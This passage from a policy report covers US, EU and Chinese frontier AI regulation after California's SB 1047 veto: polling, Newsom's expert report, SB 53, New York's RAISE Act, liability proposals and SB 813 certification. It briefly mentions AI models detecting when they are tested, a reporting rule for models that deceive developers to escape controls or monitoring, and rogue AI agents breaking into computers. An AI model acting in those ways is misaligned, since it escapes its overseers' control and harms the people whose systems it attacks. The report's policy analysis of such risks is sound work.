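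Newsom also faced pressure from his own party. On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged him to veto the bill, in a letter organised by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. They argued that developers could not reasonably control everything users did, and stressed the likely effect on open-source software, according to Roll Call. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, publicly opposed the bill the next day. The American Prospect could find no earlier case of her opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill.

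The magazine also examined the politicians' finances. Lofgren and two other signatories, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had together received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. That figure includes donations from the companies' employees. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many of those employees live, so the money doesn't show that anyone bought the letter. Pelosi's household owned between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia stock and options.

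The bill's supporters had less money than its opponents but included some famous people. Elon Musk endorsed the bill, though he called the decision to do so a "tough call". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry asked Newsom to sign it.

### Why the polls disagreed

Both sides claimed that the public agreed with them. Most of the polls came from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised a rival poll by Bold Decision. Each of the three polls below questioned about 1,000 Californians, so chance cannot explain a gap of more than 30 points.

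| Poll, 2024 | What people read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | It requires safety tests and creates liability for catastrophic harm if a developer took too little care. Arguments for and against | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision, August | It creates a new agency and could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars. Arguments against only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | It requires safety protocols and audits, creates a new board and lets the Attorney General sue. Arguments for and against | 62% | 25% |

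The main reason for the difference is the wording. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) prints the questions in full. Before asking about the bill, interviewers told people that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs in five years. They then described the bill without mentioning safety tests or catastrophes. The bill did include the new agency at the time, though legislators dropped it days later. Fines of tens of millions of dollars were also possible, but only for developers of models that had cost more than $100 million to train, and few people would call those developers small start-ups.

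AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) was fairer. Respondents read that opponents accused the bill's supporters of fear-mongering and expected the bill to drive companies out of the state. But the question described the bill as making a careless company pay for a catastrophe, which few people object to. AIPI found 65% support in early August and 70% later that month.

AIPI's September poll is the best of these polls. AIPI agreed the wording with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. The question mentioned the new board, the lawsuits and the possible damage to open-source AI. Even so, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. Two other polls found even more support, but their questions are harder to assess. The Center for AI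 Safety's lobbying arm, a co-sponsor of the bill, found 77% support in May, and a national YouGov poll found nearly 80% in September.

AIPI's July poll suggests why Newsom could veto a popular bill. Most voters cared much less about the outcome than the companies did. In the poll, 38% of respondents weren't sure how their representatives should vote on the bill, and 47% said a legislator's support for it would make no difference to their own vote at the next election.

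In the same poll, roughly seven in ten people wanted developers of large models to be liable for catastrophic harm, but only 53% wanted a new state office to oversee them.

### The group that Newsom appointed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help the state design better rules. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, co-led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Supporters had reason to fear that the group would reject the bill's approach.

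The group was more balanced than that. One of its senior advisers, Joseph Gonzalez, had signed the petition for a veto, and another, Dawn Song, had co-written the scientists' 2024 consensus paper. Bengio, Hadfield and Lessig reviewed the draft, as did Ion Stoica, who had also signed the petition.

The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out on 17 June 2025. Li and colleagues took no position on any bill but set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". They thought developers should publish more about where they get their data, how they keep models safe and secure, how they test them before release, and what happens after release. They recommended independent checks on what developers publish, with legal protection for the outside researchers who carry them out. They also favoured protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm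 after release.

On some points the group came close to contradicting the governor. Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, and Li and colleagues replied that such evidence includes modelling and historical comparison as well as harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advised the state to revise or replace them as the technology changed. The group concentrated on frontier models, although Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for paying too little attention to where systems are used.

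The group supported Newsom's doubts about regulating models by size. It cited DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, as a sign that developers needed less computing power to reach a given level of performance. But it found stronger evidence of danger than at the time of the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one study, and models could often detect when they were being tested, so tests might underestimate the harm models could do.

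None of the eight principles calls for licensing. Li and colleagues suggested that existing regulators might be able to handle many of the problems that incident reports revealed without new AI-specific powers, though they wanted the state to look for gaps. They praised the rules for over-the-counter medicines, but drew lessons from them about clear standards and disclosure rather than official approval before sale.

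The principles also do not include a new liability rule. Li and colleagues discussed liability mainly as what happens when legislators do nothing. One of their examples was Robert Tappan Morris, a student who in 1988 released a self-copying program that infected 5–10% of the computers on the internet within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses his program exploited remained. Lawsuits against tobacco companies uncovered what the companies had known about smoking and led to a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years, but only after decades of illness.

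They expected that if companies published their safety practices and outsiders verified them, careful companies would face less risk in court and careless ones would face more. This reasoning applies to negligence but not to strict liability, under which a company can be liable however careful it was.

SB 1047 had contained most of what the group recommended, including published safety plans, outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The group left out the parts of the bill that companies had most reason to fear, such as the duty to take reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener then based the next bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations.

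### Did the endorsements make a difference?

Wiener clearly valued the scientists' support. His office quoted Hinton and pointed to Bengio's support both when the bill passed and when Newsom vetoed it. Wiener also cited the "leading AI minds" behind the bill to dismiss Newsom's complaint about evidence.

The votes are weak evidence that the scientists' support persuaded legislators. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 more than two months before Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell wrote their August letter, and nine senators voted against it after the letter. The letter may still have kept opposition from growing further, because the companies were campaigning against the bill at the same time. Legislators had also changed the text, so the two votes were on different versions of the bill.

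Eminent scientists took both sides on SB 1047. Li, LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed the bill, and Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* listed other researchers who did. After the veto, Ng thanked the "experts, engineers, and activists" who had fought the bill, in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. Because the experts were divided, Newsom, who already worried about losing companies, could veto the bill without appearing to reject science.

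Access to Newsom may have mattered more than the scientists' eminence. He said that the decision on such a bill depended on "who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. If he meant it, companies that hired his acquaintances gained an advantage. But he may have been joking, and he might have vetoed the bill without any lobbying.

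AIPI's September poll tested the effect of well-known names on voters. Respondents read a list of supporters that included Hinton, Bengio, Musk and the Los Angeles Times, and a list of opponents that included Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor. They sided with the supporters by 48% to 33%, a much smaller lead than the 62% to 25% for the bill itself. The smaller lead can't be attributed to Hinton and Bengio, because the lists also included politicians and Musk, who is polarising. A better test would mention the scientists to only a random half of respondents, though it would still measure their effect on voters rather than on Newsom.

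None of this evidence isolates the effect of the scientists' endorsements. The endorsements most likely helped Wiener defend the bill and made it harder for Newsom to dismiss the risks, but they were not enough to get it signed.

Bengio's influence is easier to trace after the veto. After rejecting the bill Bengio supported, the governor appointed Li and colleagues to develop a replacement. They based their account of AI's abilities and risks directly on an international scientific report that Bengio had led, with contributions from 96 experts.

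## How much of what the scientists asked for is now law?

By December 2026 legislators had enacted much of what the scientists wanted on reporting but little of what they wanted on liability. No American or European law required a licence to train or release a frontier model.

Governor Newsom signed Senator Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. In Europe, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them.

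| Consensus paper, 2024 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of frontier systems and data sets, throughout their life cycle | In part, through filings with the Attorney General | In part, through published reports and confidential summaries | In part; companies register, but not each model | Mostly; developers notify the Commission of the largest models and document their data |
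| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for employees who work on these risks | No | Yes |
| Liability for foreseeable, preventable harm | In part; the state could have sought damages | No new liability for harm | No new liability for harm | No; a separate directive covers defective products |
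| Developers must show that risks are acceptable | No; they judged this themselves | No; they publish their own assessments | No; they publish their own safety plans | In part; they must assess and reduce risks, and the Commission can check |
| Rules that tighten automatically at capability milestones | No | No; developers set their own milestones | No | No |
| Power to halt development and deployment | In part; a court could have blocked a release | No | No | In part; the Commission can demand a model's withdrawal |
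| Readiness to license future systems | No | No | No | No |

Most of the scientists' demands that legislators have adopted require companies to disclose information. Legislators have been much slower to give anyone the power to stop a company or hold it liable.

### Registers, reports and audits

New York has the closest thing to a register in the United States. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The entries identify companies, whereas Bengio and colleagues wanted information about each system and its data. An official investigating an incident could find a contact at the developer, but could not look up which model was involved.

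TechCrunch reported in June 2025 that Hinton and Bengio both supported the RAISE Act. The bill was stronger then than the law that takes effect in January, because Governor Hochul negotiated large changes before signing it.

California has no register, but SB 53 requires developers to publish some of the information a register would contain. According to AGORA's copy of the act, anyone who releases a frontier model must publish a report giving its release date, its intended uses, any restrictions on its use and a way to contact the company. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, the successor to SB 1047's safety protocol.

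This information comes later than the scientists wanted. They asked for registration while a system is still in development, but a developer can publish its SB 53 report on the day the model goes on sale. The state may learn a little earlier about models used internally, because large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53 requires nothing about training data, but another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026.

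The rule on reporting incidents has a larger gap, because legislators narrowed several of its categories to events that cause harm. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless the theft injured or killed someone or led to a catastrophe. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could also argue that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable under SB 53, since it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

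SB 53 covers one kind of warning sign that comes before any harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This behaviour is close to what worries the scientists most, but developers can report only the deception they notice.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires third-party audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to placate opponents. Governor Newsom has since signed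 two bills on independent audits of AI systems. Virginia's legislators have only told officials to study whether private verification organisations would work.

Of the rules now in force, the EU's notification and documentation rules come closest to the registration that the scientists described. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission can learn about a model before it is finished. The developer must also keep technical documentation on how it trained the model and on what data, provide it on request, and publish a summary of the training content.

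The AI Act also requires developers of these models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice sets out how they can do this. In 2024 the European Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the working groups that drafted the code. Under its safety chapter, companies should define levels of risk, partly by what a model can do, and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They should send the Commission a report justifying that judgment by the time the model goes on the market.

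Such a report is much like a safety case, though the developer doesn't have to wait for anyone to accept it. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. A company that refuses still has to comply with the act and show in some other way that it does.

China's registration rules can work like licensing. Since August 2023, a company has had to submit a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A national standard describes the tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5% of the questions on a list it should answer.

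Officials also test the models by asking them questions, many about politics, as the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024). The process can take months. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 346 services.

Chinese law treats this as a filing rather than a permit, but for the company it works much like a permit if officials can refuse the filing and the company cannot launch without it. China is the best example of a country where releasing a model to the public can require something like permission. However, the system screens mainly for illegal and politically sensitive content, and it exempts research and internal use. A company can train the most powerful model in the country without filing under these rules, as long as it does not offer the model to the public.

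### From a licence to a power to block

No major jurisdiction appears to require government permission to train a frontier model. The US Senate came closest to proposing this in September 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their blueprint. Less than two months earlier, Bengio and Russell had both asked their subcommittee for licensing.

The senators' blueprint called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses like facial recognition. Companies would have had to register information about their models, test them before release and report incidents. The senators also wanted Congress to ensure that victims could sue. The plan included all three remedies, but it was a short outline and Congress never enacted it.

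Two years later the same senators proposed a weaker bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, but their models would not have had to pass the tests. A developer that released a model without taking part would have owed at least $1 million a day in fines.

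In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Companies that failed to comply would have faced fines and injunctions. The draft took roughly the same approach as the state laws, with Illinois's audits added, and would not have required developers to get permission before releasing a model.

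The Senate talks of September 2026 went further. John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill covering the most advanced models. According to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), the bill would have created a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block the release of some models it considered unsafe, and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court.

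A power to block differs from a licence mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. Suppose developers finish twelve frontier models in a year and the government has enough experts to examine five. A licensing law would keep the other seven off the market until officials examined them, whereas a power to block would let them go on sale unexamined. American drug law before 1962 was similar to a power to block.

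Once officials have refused a model, a licensing system and a power to block are much alike, because under either one the company has to go to court to release it. So a power to block could work nearly as well as a licence if officials hear about every model early enough to test it. It would work badly if they first heard of a model on its release day, especially if the developer had published the weights. Like a licence that applies only to release, it could also miss models that companies use internally.

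To get officials the information they would need, the negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would have moved American law towards the scientists' view that developers should have to make the case for safety. The size of the change would have depended on what happened to a company whose proof was unconvincing.

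The senators disagreed on who should do the testing. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Cruz described the aim more narrowly, as addressing catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". A bill that followed his description might not have covered agents that break into other companies' computers, although such break-ins had helped prompt the talks.

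On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. The negotiators had still not published the bill's text by 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

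Congress passed no such law before the 3 November elections, in which Democrats won control of both houses. When the new Congress meets in January, Thune and Cruz will lose the posts from which they ran the talks. Unfinished bills also lapse when a Congress ends, so legislators would have to reintroduce the Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill.

Democrats plan new bills. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trahan intends to propose that independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI developers. Zoe Lofgren, who organised the congressional letter urging Newsom to veto SB 1047, hopes to chair the House Science Committee. She wants "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation.

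President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, which Trump would find harder to veto. They will also control the committees, so they can compel AI executives to testify. In October Lofgren and other senior House Democrats had to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies to describe their security practices and report any unintended actions by their AI systems. Under the registration that the scientists proposed, the government would already have much of this information.

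### What a developer could have to pay

The fines in the new state laws are small. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. SB 1047 would have allowed up to $20 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $200 million to train. SB 53 also requires smaller companies that train frontier models to publish a report and disclose incidents, but it sets fines only for large developers.

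The RAISE Act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Europe, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because California can now fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework even if the breach has put no one in danger. The developer can still weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change may embarrass the company or draw objections from journalists and rivals, but the state has no power under the act to reject it.

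Both state laws were tougher in earlier versions:

- **SB 53.** Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the audits. They raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- **RAISE Act.** The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's changes reduced the fines and removed the ban, which had been the closest thing in either law to SB 1047's central duty.

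Neither law makes developers liable for the harm their models do. Victims still have to rely on ordinary law, mainly negligence, and SB 53 expressly leaves their rights under it unchanged. SB 53 may help them a little, because if a developer publishes a framework and then ignores it, a plaintiff's lawyer has written evidence of what the company itself thought a careful developer would do.

The scientists also wanted developers to be liable if their safety claims later proved false. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exemption seems fair as a rule about honesty, but it means the ban doesn't cover honest mistakes, where the scientists' demand would have added most to existing law.

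In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that dealt with victims' difficulties more directly. It kept fault as the basis for most claims but would have made those claims easier to prove. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim proved that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

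European victims will still have the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove carelessness. Courts will be able to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That would help someone injured by a chatbot, but only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The directive also excludes purely financial losses and models that have not been put on the market.

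American legislators have proposed several liability laws but passed none. Senator Dick Durbin introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025 to apply product liability to AI. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, victims could have sued developers over a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product. The last of these comes close to the scientists' demand on safety claims. Courts could also have held a developer liable for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, even if the victim could not point to a better one, which would have answered part of Weil's objection to negligence law. The bill did not define the phrase, so judges would have had to.

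The idea has some Republican support. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, that would have imposed a duty of care on AI developers and on businesses that deploy AI. They would have had to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Stone in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. This wording is close to the liability clause in the scientists' 2023 preprint, but Blackburn's duty also covered businesses that only use AI.

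At a hearing on 30 September 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability would go beyond anything in the consensus paper. It could also deter executives who are not worried about damages, because a company can pay an executive's fine but cannot serve their prison sentence. Prosecutors would still face the problem of intent that complicates the civil case over the Hugging Face breach, unless Congress made recklessness or negligence sufficient for a conviction.

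A week later Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). A third party is someone who never bought or used the product, such as Hugging Face in the July breach. Cantwell published a separate framework on catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trahan plans to pursue the CLAIM Act in the new Congress.

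### How Congress could remove the state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state law by forbidding the states to regulate a subject, even if it sets few rules of its own. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

Trump's December 2025 order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but a president cannot overturn those laws alone. They stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

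Members of Congress have tried several times to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing them. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language against state enforcement, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

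That draft shows how much can depend on a definition. It would have overridden state rules "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model, where development meant anything a developer did before deployment. DLA Piper's quotation of the clause suggests the following results for California:

- The parts of SB 53 about securing unreleased weights and managing internal use would probably have gone, because they concern what a company does before release.
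- The duty to report incidents involving a released model would have had a better chance of surviving. Trahan's office wrote that developers would report incidents to state as well as federal regulators.
- Ordinary negligence law would probably have survived, because it applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI. A developer might still have argued that a claim about careless training was a way of regulating development.

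The bill under discussion in the Senate in September instead defined the override by risk, and would have barred states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, including the risk that someone uses a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 exist largely to deal with such risks, so a broad version of that clause could have made most of their requirements unenforceable.

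Whether this would be a loss depends on what Congress put in place of the state rules. Trahan's office presented the House draft as a way to make the best state rules national. The draft would have extended to the whole country the audits that only Illinois had required, and given developers one set of rules instead of several. But the override could take effect at once, while the federal standards took years to write. If Congress gave the Commerce Department two years to write them, developers could have fewer duties during that time than they have now.

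Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum and letting the states add to it. Twenty organisations, including the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports, asked Senate leaders for this in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They also wanted mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government, because they did not trust companies to write their own. Five people signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, but Bengio, Hinton and Russell did not sign.

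The November elections make it less likely that Congress will override state laws without replacing them, since Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote. They will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority to enact federal standards. Unless one side gives way or a court strikes the state laws down, developers will remain subject mainly to the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

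## Do the scientists who warn of catastrophe agree on these remedies?

They agree more about the danger than about what to do. Bengio and Hinton both put their names to all five of these texts:

| Text | Main request | Signatories include |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus paper, May 2024 | Registration, liability for foreseeable harm, readiness to license | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Hadfield |
| Letter on SB 1047, August 2024 | A law requiring safety tests and precautions | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Lessig |
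| Letter on SB 813, April 2025 | Voluntary certification, with legal protection for developers who get it | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Hadfield, Lessig |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions are met | Bengio, Hinton, Russell |
| Letter on containment, October 2026 | An international body to set standards and record failures | Bengio, Hinton, Hadfield |

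Most of these requests are compatible. A government could register frontier models, make developers pay for harm and forbid superintelligence at the same time. The 2024 demand for liability and the 2025 letter on SB 813 are harder to reconcile, because the version of the bill that the letter endorsed would have stopped most victims of certified AI from suing.

### A certificate in exchange for legal protection

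SB 813 drew on "regulatory markets", an idea that Hadfield and Jack Clark had been developing since 2019. The government chooses a goal, such as an acceptable accident rate, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Every AI company has to buy regulation from one of them but can choose which. Hadfield and Clark expected competition to produce better methods than officials could devise on their own.

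Dean Ball, the sceptic of AI regulation who helped word AIPI's September 2024 poll, proposed a voluntary version. Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Under Ball's plan, a developer could choose to have a private body certify that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, nobody could sue the developer under ordinary injury law for what users did with its models. If a thief used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the account holder could sue the thief but not the developer. Ball wanted to certify companies rather than models, because developers now update their models almost weekly.

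Ball was also a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, as of March 2025, would have worked like this, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025):

1. A private organisation sends California's Attorney General a plan for auditing AI and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
2. The Attorney General assesses the plan, the staff's qualifications and the organisation's independence from the industry, and can approve the organisation for three years but cannot change its plan.
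3. The organisation certifies AI products whose developers have taken "heightened care" and followed best practice.
4. If a certified product injures someone or damages property, the certificate is a defence in court against any claim except one for intentional misconduct.
5. The organisation can withdraw a certificate, and the Attorney General can withdraw the organisation's approval, for example if a product it certified causes significant harm.

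The legal protection was much broader than Ball's. It covered the developer's own carelessness as well as users' crimes, and it also protected businesses that deployed the product. The committee's staff imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

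Twenty-one academics and policy experts described this as "certain legal protections" in the open letter that Fathom (2025) published on 17 April. They called SB 813 the best-designed model yet, though they said they might disagree about other policies. One of them was Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for strict liability two years earlier. Fathom hoped to become one of the certifying organisations.

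### Does a safe harbour weaken liability or clarify it?

Under negligence law, a developer can't know before release what a jury will later consider reasonable. A safe harbour could fix this, because experts could write a standard for what care is required and revise it faster than legislators can amend a statute. The developer would also have to convince an outsider that it had been careful, which is part of what the scientists wanted in 2024.

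But the protection depends on how good the standard is. The developer in the earlier example can spend $50 million on safeguards to cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%, and can afford to pay for the disaster. Suppose that after a disaster, a jury would certainly find the developer negligent if it had skipped the safeguards, and would have a 20% chance of doing so even if it had bought them.

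| | Expected damages without a certificate | Expected damages with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the safeguards | 20% × 0.2% × $10 billion = $4 million | $0 |
| Skips the safeguards | 1% × $10 billion = $100 million | $0 |

A developer will buy the safeguards if certification requires them, but otherwise a certified developer has no financial reason to. The certificate is worth $4 million to a careful company and $100 million to a careless one, so careless companies would be a lenient certifier's most eager customers. The committee's staff feared that certifiers would compete for business by lowering their standards.

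Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government would monitor results and remove private regulators whose clients did too much harm. This could work well for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for the government to compare one regulator's clients with another's. But it would work badly for catastrophes, because a lax regulator could have a perfect record until one happened.

The staff also worried that, after certification, the developer would have little reason to keep looking for new dangers, and that a business using the product would have a reason to avoid looking for them, since a court might treat harm from a danger the business knew about as intentional.

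The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, argued that the standards did not need the immunity, because courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care and disregard a bad one. That seems right, but few companies would join a voluntary scheme without immunity, because they gain little by paying for an audit that a jury might ignore. Even with the immunity, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear.

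### What California kept

Less than two weeks after the letter, at a hearing on 29 April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless there was evidence to the contrary. Businesses that deployed the product lost their protection altogether.

By January 2026 legislators had rebuilt the bill around a new state commission (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 813*, 2026). By July it offered voluntary safety standards and no protection from lawsuits. The final version, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, also left out the commission.

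The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. These organisations can charge the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

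Legislators dropped the legal protection. A developer can show a jury its audit, and the jury can still find it negligent. The Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do roughly this. The law is more consistent with the scientists' 2024 position on liability than the bill they endorsed was, but legislators also removed the main reward for joining.

Congress could solve the problem of voluntary audits by making them compulsory. The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would have had a federal centre license verification organisations and required large developers to hire one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). That is closer to Hadfield and Clark's original design than SB 813 ever was. The government would license the inspectors but not the models.

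The same month, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked for something stricter. He wanted qualified third parties to test the largest models and the government to block or reverse the release of any that failed, as the FAA can with aircraft. His proposal was tougher than the bill that five of the best-known advocates of regulation had praised a year earlier.

### The case for prohibition

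On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon had joined Hinton in signing. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

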